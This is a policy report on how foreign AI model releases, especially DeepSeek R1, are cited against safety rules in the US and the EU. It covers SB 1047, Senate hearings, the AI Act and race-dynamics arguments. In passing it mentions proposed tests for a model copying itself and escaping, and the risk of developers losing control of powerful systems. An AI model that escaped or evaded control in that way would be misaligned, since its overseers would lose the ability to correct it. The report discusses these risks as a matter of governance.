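# How foreign AI model releases are used in arguments against domestic safety rules

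## The argument and what it needs to be true

When a foreign laboratory releases a strong AI model, companies, officials and expert witnesses often cite it as a reason to drop, delay or weaken domestic AI safety rules. On 27 January 2025, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the model showed Trump had been right to rescind an executive order of President Biden's. Among other things, the order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Sacks wrote that it had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added, "Obviously not." Gilad Abiri quotes the post in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Eighteen months later, Sacks cited another Chinese model, Kimi K3, in a warning about American regulation, as Constantin reported in *Trump's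 AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose the AI race"* (2026).

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. The leading American developers mostly keep the weights of their frontier models on servers they control and sell access to the models. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model such as R1, including to remove the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests. Once people have copied the weights, nobody can recall them.

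In this report, a safety rule is a binding duty on AI developers to test, report, secure or withhold models because of the harm the models could do. This definition excludes copyright law and controls on chip exports, although speakers often bring them into the same argument. In the United States, a safety rule can come from the federal government or a state. Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Congress can replace state rules with a federal one or displace them without replacing them. A rival release is a named model from a foreign developer that someone cites in a domestic policy argument, as Sacks cited R1.

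### Four premises

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The rival release shows that the domestic lead in AI is small or gone.
2. The safety rule would slow domestic developers.
3. The rule would not bind foreign developers.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harm the rule prevents.

Sacks's post covers every part of the argument except the comparison of harms. R1 was direct evidence only about the lead. A model's test scores don't show how many weeks a year an American developer spends on a reporting duty, or how likely an accident is without that duty, so those points need separate evidence.

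Suppose the rule raises the chance of losing the lead by *p* and lowers the chance of some accident or attack by *q*. Let *D* be the damage from losing the lead and *H* the harm from the accident or attack. Dropping the rule makes sense only if *p* × *D* is greater than *q* × *H*. A rival release can raise *p*, since a short lead is easier to lose than a long one. The size of the increase depends on the rule. A requirement that delays a developer by two days adds little to the risk of losing the lead, even if the lead is only three months.

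The premise about foreign developers is true in a narrow sense. An American rule does not govern how a company in China trains its models, though a legislature can attach duties to anyone who sells in its market. But China has had its own binding rules for public generative AI services since August 2023, including security assessments and algorithm filings. Drawing on the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Abiri reports that the assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot by roughly six months, and that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks. Much of the Chinese regime concerns political content, however, and Beijing dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft rules. The delays do not show whether Chinese firms would accept a duty to test for, say, help with bioweapons.

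### Four ways of using a release

Speakers draw at least four conclusions from a foreign rival's model release, often in the same paragraph. Each conclusion depends on a competitive claim, a checkable statement about how a foreign model or industry compares with the domestic one in capability, cost or use. The most convenient measure for comparing capability is the capability lag, which is the number of months between a country's best model and the earlier foreign model that performed equally well.

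| What the speaker concludes | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The lead is closing | The lag shrinks over several releases, on tests the foreign developer could not have trained for | The lag holds steady or grows |
| The rule is futile, because the capability is available abroad anyway | The foreign model matches the domestic one at the specific dangerous task, and people can freely get it | The foreign model fails at that task, or manages it only after defenders have had time to prepare |
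| Strict rules hand the market to foreign open-weight models | Customers switch after a rule takes effect, and switch more where it applies | Customers switch just as fast without a rule, for price or convenience |
| Safeguards make domestic products worse | The same model does worse at legitimate work with its safeguards on, and a law requires them | The loss is small, or the company chose the safeguards itself |

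Even the claim about the lead is hard to check. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, according to Stanford figures that Abiri cites. But Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's V3, the model underneath R1, was close to American models seven to ten months older. He also wrote that R1 essentially replicated OpenAI's o1, which had appeared in preview four months before. These figures can all be right, because votes on everyday questions may converge while the models still differ on hard programming work. Amodei was also judging a competitor. A single release cannot show a trend, and a developer that gets its results by distillation, which is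 training one model on the outputs of another, may follow closely without being able to overtake.

Whether a domestic safety rule is futile depends on whether foreign models have the specific dangerous capability it addresses, not on how they rank overall. Timing also matters a great deal. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model strong at finding software flaws, to selected partners only. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that the model helped the browser Firefox get more security fixes in one month than in all of 2025. No law required the restricted release, but the case shows how a delay can help, because those flaws are already fixed when a foreign model arrives months later. A rule requiring developers to protect model weights from theft remains useful whatever foreign models can do, since theft is one way those models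 could improve.

The futility argument partly conflicts with the argument about protecting the lead. If foreign models can already do everything domestic ones can, there is no lead to protect. Someone who makes both arguments has to claim that the dangerous capability already exists abroad but some more valuable capability does not. That can be true, but R1's leaderboard rank does not establish it.

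Claims about lost markets need evidence on why customers switch. Soon after R1's release, Amodei said on ChinaTalk, a policy podcast, that a model's strength accounted for 80 to 90 percent of how much it mattered as a competitor, and that he had seen no evidence of customers preferring open weights for their own sake. In May 2026 Anthropic added that businesses were still adopting Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier models. Anthropic sells closed models, so usage data from a party without a stake in them would carry more weight. Claims that safety laws make products worse need evidence that the laws caused the excessive refusals or access limits, because companies also add these for their own reasons, including reputation and liability.

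### Abiri's three assumptions

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the policy of giving up oversight for speed, and dealing with the problems after winning, "Regulation Sacrifice". He asks whether the policy would deliver the security it is meant to provide, leaving aside whether the race is real. For that, he argues, three things must be true. The lead gained through speed has to last. Rules have to slow development enough that removing them would speed it up meaningfully. And reaching the frontier first has to add more security than hasty, lightly governed deployment takes away.

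He uses the convergence figures above to dispute that the lead is durable. The convergence happened even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity, and $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion. He argues that advantages are lost through published research, leaked or open weights, researchers who change employers, and falling costs. The price of running a model of a given quality fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in about two years.

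Sacks read R1 as a sign that America could not risk having rules its rival would not share. If Abiri is right, R1 is also a sign that any lead America gained by dropping those rules would soon disappear, and the faster the rival catches up, the less America gains by dropping them.

Abiri is less convincing on whether safety rules slow developers down. Much of his evidence comes from British financial firms, car makers and drug approvals, where well-designed rules went together with faster approval or more investment. He grants that bad rules do slow firms down, as the Dodd-Frank banking law did. None of this measures what a testing requirement costs a frontier developer. The blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, puts that cost under recent American safety bills at about 1 percent of training costs.

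On net security, he considers three periods: cyberattacks and disinformation soon, then wider access to biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. He gives much the same answer for each, that whatever the leader builds in a hurry reaches its adversaries within months, and the leader has meanwhile given up the tools for managing it. That answer depends heavily on how fast AI spreads, so the assumption of a durable lead matters more to the case than the other two assumptions do.

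### Why a short lead could still matter

Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if even a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits. Many people in the field think it could. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this view the dominance doctrine. On this view, once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, the developer with the best systems also improves fastest, so any gap widens. The paper quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of "mere months" could then be decisive, and Amodei, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

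If capability, on some scale, doubles every twelve months, a developer six months ahead has systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same lead makes them 64 times as capable. Abiri's convergence figures come from 2024 and early 2025, so they cannot rule out such a speed-up. The lag could stay constant, or even shrink a little, while the capability gap grew steeply.

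So the reply is serious, and it repairs the weakest part of the argument by making *D*, the damage from losing the lead, enormous. But the same belief makes *H* enormous too, because a system powerful enough to give one country dominance over the rest would also do terrible damage if its makers lost control of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how counting only *D* could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control because falling behind seems worse.

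*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the disagreement as a game in which two countries each decide whether to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Racing includes declining to impose rules on one's own developers. If neither country races, each gets 3. If both do, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people who cite a rival release against a safety rule often have something like it in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept for the sake of argument that AGI is close and would give its owner decisive power, but they still reject the game's numbers because racing raises the risk of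 catastrophe for the winner as well. They also deny that the other country's choice is fixed. Racing makes the rival more likely to race, while deterrence and offers of cooperation make it less likely to.

Someone can also think the lead matters without wanting fewer rules. On ChinaTalk, Amodei called the objection that China would "just jump ahead" if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct". But he said a country two years ahead could spend six months making its own systems safe and still be in front, and he proposed widening the gap by restricting chip exports to China. If the lead were seven months, a rule that caused a six-month delay would use up nearly all of it, while a one-week delay would hardly affect it. Evidence about the size of the lead and the delay from a particular rule can therefore inform the dispute. In 2026 Anthropic estimated the American lead at several months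 or more, and warned that near parity could make governments reluctant to adopt safety policies at all. Export controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company has a commercial interest in them.

### Where the argument appears

Most of the evidence of who has used the argument, and against which rule, is in four kinds of document. One is congressional testimony, which consists of a written statement and then questions from members, who can press a witness on a weak claim. Some committees put witnesses under oath, and deliberate falsehood to Congress can be a crime, but that threat hardly applies to a forecast such as "we will lose the race". Witnesses also cite competition with China for different purposes. In December 2025 Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, used it to ask a Senate committee for tighter control of chips, which is a different request from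 Sacks's.

An agency preparing a policy may publish a request for comment, which anyone can answer in writing. These submissions are the best place to match a claim about competition to the rule at stake, because companies usually say what they want the government to do. OpenAI's March 2025 submission, for example, warned about China and asked for relief from state AI laws. But nobody cross-examines the writer, and the same is true of company policy papers like Anthropic's. Those papers give the fullest reasoning and the most figures, though they cover only what the company chooses to discuss.

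Federal law requires companies and firms that lobby Congress or the executive branch to file quarterly disclosures of roughly how much they spent or earned, which bills or topics they worked on, and which chambers or agencies they contacted. They do not have to say which side they took or what they argued, and a company reports one spending figure for all its federal lobbying. A filing can therefore show that a developer lobbied on a preemption bill in a given quarter, but not whether anyone in the meeting brought up a Chinese model.

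## Before DeepSeek R1: Senate hearings and California's SB 1047, 2023–2024

The argument Sacks made about R1 in January 2025 was already familiar in Washington and Sacramento, but until then the people making it had mostly talked about "China" or "adversarial countries" in general. In 2023 there were also fewer Chinese models to name. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, September 2023) described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the main producers of the leading models, with Meta and others offering weaker open ones, and did not discuss any Chinese developer.

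### "AI nationalism" in the Senate

Between May 2023 and September 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI". Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined about 15 hours of recordings covering all six hearings and 21 witnesses. She used thematic analysis, grouping passages by recurring idea, to identify shared beliefs about what AI is and does. Industry witnesses often expressed three beliefs that senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. Leach calls the third belief AI nationalism.

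Leach argues that this belief made light regulation look American and the alternatives look foreign. Rijul Gupta, chief executive of the company DeepMedia, warned senators against "the Chinese model approach" to regulation. He contrasted China's state-driven rules with Europe's rights-driven ones and America's market-driven tradition. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, wanted to balance concerns about security and abuse "against preserving the U.S. lead". Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, though the reason she gave was innovation.

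Gupta described China as an over-regulated country that America should not copy, while Dally worried about losing a lead. Gupta's description slightly weakens Dally's concern, because an American rule is less of a competitive handicap if Chinese developers already work under heavy state control.

Dally also made an early version of the argument that rules are futile. He said the "AI genie" was already out of the bottle because anyone could send AI software "anywhere in the world at the press of a button". He did not say which software he meant or what it could do. None of the witnesses and senators Leach quotes on these points named a foreign model, so there was very little to check.

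Leach's study shows that witnesses made the nationalist argument but not how common it was, because she chose quotations as representative examples and did not count how many witnesses voiced each belief. She puts industry's share at ten of sixteen participants, but her appendix lists 21. Her category for this argument is also broad enough to include a plea by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that new laws should not stop work by small companies, researchers and open-source developers, even though he mentions no other country in it.

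### Altman's licensing proposal

Altman made the plea on 16 May 2023, at the first hearing, where he also proposed one of the strictest safety rules any AI executive has asked for. When Senator John Kennedy asked him what he would do, Altman described a new agency that would license the development of AI above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also called for safety standards, with tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself and escaping, and for audits by independent experts. He wanted small companies to be exempt.

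Leach concludes that neither Altman nor the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, would consider regulation that slowed development. She does not discuss the licensing proposal, which counts against this conclusion because an agency that can refuse a licence can slow development a great deal. Blumenthal also published a framework with Senator Josh Hawley in September 2023 that included licensing. In *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024), Goldman recalled that many people were suspicious of Altman's request, at a time when people worried that regulation would favour a few large developers over everyone else.

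### What SB 1047 required

Congress did not create the agency. California came closer to a binding rule with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that both houses had passed by 29 August 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered versions of those models given further training that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

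Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down fully, and write a safety protocol that included tests. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes a model committed with little human oversight. Other comparably grave harms counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not. Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state attorney general, who could sue them.

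The bill was weaker than Altman's idea in one important way, because it did not require officials to approve a model before its release. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the June version by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, stated that the bill created no licensing regime. According to the committee, the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of the computing power needed for the bill to cover them.

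### What the opponents wrote about competition

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024. The company mentioned China once, when it argued that a clear federal framework would help America keep its advantage over "countries like China". It supported federal regulation, praised the Biden executive order that Sacks would later attack, and backed a bill to strengthen the US AI Safety Institute's standing.

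So OpenAI used the competitive claim to argue about who should make the rules. This is a weak objection to SB 1047, because a federal law with the same tests would take up as much of a developer's time. Competition with China could only be a reason to avoid the extra work of complying with several different state laws, and no other state then had a law like this one. OpenAI also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, but it didn't estimate either effect. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws of this kind, and when Altman returned to the Senate that May, he was much less favourable to government approval for models.

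The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made the most direct claim about a rival. In its letter of 2 August, a16z (2024) wrote that foreign companies, "in particular Chinese companies, are rapidly catching up" with the best American models, and argued that this made it the worst time to introduce "unproven and arbitrary burdens". The letter named no Chinese model. Its evidence was a *New York Times* article from the week before, cited in a footnote. The article, reprinted in the Deccan Herald as *China is closing the AI gap with the United States*, describes Kling, a video generator from Kuaishou that anyone could use while OpenAI's Sora remained closed to the public; a chatbot model from the start-up 01.AI that scored nearly as well as the leading American ones on common tests; and an Alibaba model at the top of a leaderboard for open-source systems.

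That footnote is the closest any of these opponents came to citing a rival release, and the releases behind it had little to do with the bill. Kling generated short videos, while SB 1047 covered weapons, cyberattacks and crimes by autonomous systems. OpenAI had chosen to hold back Sora, which no law required. The chatbot scores were better evidence that the general lead was shrinking, but they did not show that a Chinese model could help cause any of the harms the bill listed.

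Andreessen Horowitz, which had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, argued that the bill would burden them. Part of its case rests on a misreading. The firm counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations and concluded that the bill would soon cover many start-ups, but that threshold applied only to further training of a model the bill already covered, while a new model had to pass 10^26. In June, Midha (2024), a partner at the firm, had called the bill "almost an asymmetric warfare against ourselves" in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, arguing that adversarial countries were not slowing down. The only foreign developer he named was Mistral, a French company in which the firm had invested, and he praised it for releasing open models that start-ups could build on.

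Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August, warning that American competitiveness would suffer if developers stopped releasing open models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She did not mention China. Twelve days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the Assembly that "the United States currently leads China in AI development" and that the lead was not guaranteed. They also argued that the bill was futile because, if California restricted open release, someone would publish the models in another state and Californians would download them from there. Later speakers made the same argument about China instead of other states.

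Many opponents worried about other states at least as much as about China. Start-ups warned that developers might move to places without such thresholds, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The industry group Chamber of Progress predicted in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that other states would "fill the void". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) expressed fear for American progress in AI but did not mention China. Meta complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and of safety tests that did not yet exist, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The article's account of Meta's letter does not mention China either.

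Alibaba's Qwen models, 01.AI's Yi and the early DeepSeek models had been public for months by August 2024. OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz, Lofgren, Eshoo and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce named none of them in their letters.

### The supporters' reply

Wiener called SB 1047 a "light touch, basic safety bill". Its supporters mostly answered the competition argument by disputing that the bill would slow anyone down. Few developers would have to comply, and the campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* pointed out that many of them had already promised the White House they would do similar testing. Goldman reported that Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety backed the bill, said most companies were already testing because of Biden's executive order, which a future administration could rescind. Trump rescinded the order five months after the bill passed.

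This reply is good as far as the tests go, because a legal duty to run a test adds little time if the company already runs it. But the outside audit requirement, the risk of a lawsuit, and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk were new, and the ban could in principle have delayed a developer by far more than a few days.

Wiener also responded to fears that the bill would end open release. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported in September that he pointed to the $10 million threshold for further training and to amendments that limited key duties to models "controlled by the developer". The shutdown duty, for instance, did not apply to copies that other people had downloaded.

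Few supporters of the bill addressed the China argument directly. One exception was *SB 1047*, an article in the newsletter Accountable AI, which granted that competition with China was a legitimate concern but argued that Chinese regulators were more likely to copy the bill than Chinese companies were to profit from it. This was plausible, since China had already been regulating its own chatbots for a year. The governor vetoed the bill, so the prediction was never tested.

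### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it sorted models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to even basic functions if a large model performed them. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected what had been OpenAI's main argument, that California should not regulate AI's national security risks.

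In his veto message, Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about curtailing innovation. He did not cite competition with China. The opponents' warnings about China may still have influenced him in private, but the message is not evidence that they defeated SB 1047.

### How far behind China was

Estimates of the American lead in 2024 varied widely. In April, Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said Chinese companies were about two years behind the top American ones. In May, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, put the lead at two or three years. The article that Andreessen Horowitz cited reported a much smaller gap on common tests, but said the United States remained at the forefront of research. Yiran Chen, a professor at Duke University, said in the article that Chinese companies were good at replicating and improving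 American work but less good at inventing something new.

The next few months supported the claim that China was catching up. By February 2025 the American advantage on Chatbot Arena had almost disappeared, and Amodei, a competitor, estimated that DeepSeek's V3 was less than a year behind. Either Tsai and Schmidt had overestimated the gap, or it had shrunk by a year or more within months. By 2026 the German broadcaster DW wrote that China had gone from "up to five years behind" to a few months behind. Lofgren and Eshoo were also right, since the United States was still ahead.

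Andreessen Horowitz's forecast that foreign rivals would gain ground held up better than its case against the bill. The American lead shrank even though SB 1047 never took effect and the main federal safety rule was a requirement to report tests. The bill might have sped this up, but a shrinking lead alone doesn't show that rules are to blame. American open models had also helped Chinese developers. 01.AI had built an earlier system on Meta's technology, and the National Bureau of Asian Research's *China’s Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* described some of China's most dynamic AI companies as relying on Western open models. If SB 1047 had discouraged open releases as much as its opponents feared, it would have held back some of those companies too. In the other direction, a Stanford team had by then released a model that turned out to be based on a Chinese one.

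A prediction Midha made in June 2024 has also held up well. He said that as training methods improved, models using far less than 10^26 operations would soon match the abilities of models at that threshold. DeepSeek's published figures imply that V3, released that December, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, or a thirtieth of the threshold, so SB 1047 would not have covered it even if DeepSeek had trained it in California. Midha saw this as a reason to have no rules on models at all. Newsom had the same weakness in mind when he vetoed the bill, but he asked for rules based on what a system can do and where people use it, which could cover more developers than SB 1047 would have.

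## Europe and China, where the rival models are American

Months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, European governments argued that they could lose their place in AI, mostly to American rivals, because of the European Union's AI Act. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, note that the Act covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters. Sacks's complaint about Biden's order, that China would not do the same, therefore had no real equivalent in Brussels, since OpenAI and Google would have to follow the Act in Europe just as a French start-up would. Its European critics needed another reason to think it would favour the Americans.

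### ChatGPT and the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by use, with stricter duties for uses such as law enforcement, and said little about foundation models, the large, multipurpose models behind chatbots. In May 2022 France, which then chaired the negotiations among member states, proposed regulating those models whatever their use. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. According to Chun and colleagues, its rapid spread surprised European policymakers and led to significant changes in the Act. The American release had so far led to more European rules, including binding duties for every foundation model in the version the European Parliament approved in June 2023.

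Other Europeans treated ChatGPT as a warning about dependence. The research centre IRCAI pointed out in *Beyond ChatGPT* (2023), a call for action after a meeting at the Parliament, that American companies owned the only widely used models. It feared that a monopoly on such models would bring dominance in most areas of AI, and it wanted Europe to secure its "technological sovereignty".

That June, more than 150 executives used the worry about dependence to argue against the Parliament's text. Their open letter, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), warned that heavy regulation of foundation models would drive companies and investors away and open "a critical productivity gap between the two sides of the Atlantic". All three founders of Mistral, a French developer then about two months old, signed it, as did Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. The letter names no American model. The signatories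 accepted some requirements, writing that safety testing before the release of new models was among those that "must be enforced", but they objected to fixing detailed duties in law. They wanted broad principles, with an expert body to apply them, and a binding agreement with the United States so that companies could compete on equal terms.

### France, Germany and Italy against binding duties

By November 2023 the EU's three largest economies, Germany, France and Italy, had proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document that sets out a model's size, intended uses, limitations and safety test results. Developers who broke a code of conduct would face no penalties at first, but repeated breaches could lead to them. The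 three governments also opposed a two-tier system with stricter rules for the most capable models. The paper refers to foreign competition only as a "global race of AI" and names no company or model.

In public, ministers tended to name the companies they wanted to protect. TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* reported that the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, cited Mistral when he said "before regulating, we must innovate". The German economy minister, Robert Habeck, said Aleph Alpha, a German developer, might struggle with rules that very large companies could meet. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the magazine that regulating applications instead of models was the only way "to prevent US regulatory capture".

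Habeck had supplied the missing reason, which is that a rule that binds everyone can still favour the foreign giant if compliance costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. This argument depends on what compliance would have cost Aleph Alpha, not on whose model is better, so no rival release could prove or disprove it. TIME quotes no estimate of that cost from Habeck or either company. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the governments' opposition to two tiers, since the upper tier's strict rules would not have applied to a small developer until it built one of the most capable models. Presumably the governments expected their own companies to build one.

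Mensch also made an argument unrelated to rivals. In a statement that the programmer Willison (2023) reposted, he compared foundation models to the programming language C, which governments do not regulate even though people can write malware in it. The comparison is weaker for a model that can write malware for someone who doesn't know how.

Both companies had unusual access to the governments making these arguments. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. It also reported that Aleph Alpha argued in its lobbying papers for regulating applications but not models, a position the German government adopted. Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French digital minister. While in office in 2022, he said "we need more regulation",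 even if that meant different rules from America's. By October 2023, as an adviser to Mistral and part-owner, he was warning that the Act could "kill" the company. ChatGPT's release and his stake in Mistral both came between the two statements, so outsiders can't tell which changed his mind.

### What the final Act required

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The main positions on foundation models had been these:

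| Version | Duties for foundation models in general | Extra duties for the most capable |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | Binding duties for all of them | No separate tier |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | A published model card, with no penalties at first | None |
| Commission compromise, 19 November 2023 | Light rules | A non-binding code of conduct |
| Final deal, December 2023 | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data | Binding duties to test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure |

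The Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. Chun and colleagues describe the figure as a reported compromise between demands for 10^24 and 10^26. Open-weight models can be exempt from the documentation duty, but not from the upper-tier duties.

Corporate Europe Observatory called the outcome a major victory for the big technology companies, because most of the Parliament's binding duties for ordinary foundation models had gone. But France, Germany and Italy had asked for no upper tier and got one, with binding safety rules and, eventually, fines. Even so, Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, said it was "fine". One likely reason they accepted it is that the heaviest duties were set to fall first on an American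 company, since GPT-4 was then the only model in the world above the threshold, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

President Macron was still critical on 11 December, two days after the deal. He said that Europe was "very far from the Chinese and the Americans" and risked regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent", as quoted in Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says* (2023). He added that the British would not face the same restrictions. This was true of products sold in Britain, but a British developer would have to comply with the Act to sell in the EU.

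### How Europeans read DeepSeek R1

R1 appeared in January 2025, seven months before the Act's duties for foundation models took effect. In Washington, Sacks treated it as a reason for fewer rules. European companies mostly welcomed it. Mensch called DeepSeek "China's Mistral", according to *DeepSeek*, an analysis by Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. If a Chinese company could come close to the leading American models with much less computing power, perhaps a French one could too. Aleph Alpha, which had already stopped competing to build its own models, began offering DeepSeek's to its customers.

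Regulators were more worried. European officials told CSIS that R1's success might start a race to the bottom, with companies skipping basic safeguards to release similar models quickly. Italy blocked the DeepSeek app within days over privacy. In April, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, told lawmakers that the censorship built into DeepSeek's models might put platforms that use them in breach of EU law, according to MLex's *EU services integrating DeepSeek could be violating DSA's freedom-of-expression rules* (2025). These cases involve privacy and platform laws rather than safety rules, but they show that a domestic law can apply to a foreign model where people use it.

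R1 exposed a weakness in the AI Act. Its base model, V3, was trained with roughly a third of the computing operations that would put a model in the Act's upper tier. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that DeepSeek had shown "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute", and that the threshold should change over time. He also said that many models were probably above it already. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, which published his comments, pointed out that the first observation supports lowering the threshold to catch models like DeepSeek's, while the second supports raising it so that fewer models face the strict duties. The Commission could also place an individual model in the upper tier, regardless of how much computing its training took.

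Caroli wanted the EU to treat R1 as a new model, with duties of its own. If the Commission instead classed it as a modification of an existing model, she wrote, European companies that copied its methods could escape almost all of the Act while OpenAI and Anthropic carried the heaviest duties. She thought European companies might prefer that result. The Act would then have protected them from American rivals, the opposite of what its critics had feared in 2023.

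The pressure to loosen the Act came mainly from other sources. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had criticised its duties for general-purpose models in a 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness. Vice President Vance had attacked European regulation as paralysing. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to "cut red tape".

### The appeal for a pause and the digital omnibus

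On 3 July 2025 the heads of about 50 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. The delay would cover the duties for general-purpose models, due that August, and the rules for high-risk uses, due a year later. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* quotes the letter at length, and none of the quoted passages mentions DeepSeek, ChatGPT or any other foreign model. The companies supported regulation in principle but argued that the rules were unclear and overlapping, and would hamper the use of AI "at the scale required by global competition". They also complained about the code of practice meant to explain how model developers could comply, which the Commission had still not published a month before the first of these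 deadlines. The missing code may be why Mistral asked for a delay even though its chief executive had called the law manageable.

Six days later, 52 experts, academics and organisations wrote to the Commission to oppose any delay, according to EDRi's *Open letter* (2025). The Commission declined to grant a general grace period "at this stage", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August.

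The companies did get a delay to the rules on high-risk uses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several EU digital laws, and the EU fast-tracked the part on AI. That part entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. The rules for uses such as hiring, education and border control now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months. Those for AI in products such as medical devices start in August 2028, a delay of a year. The AI part also eased some duties for smaller companies and banned AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. When White & Case wrote, the package's changes to privacy and data law were still being negotiated.

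Supporters said the omnibus would protect Europe's competitiveness, but the delay also had a practical cause. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards companies would use to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published one standard, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated that month. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, dismissed the changes as more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). White & Case likewise told its clients that the extra time did not materially reduce the work of complying.

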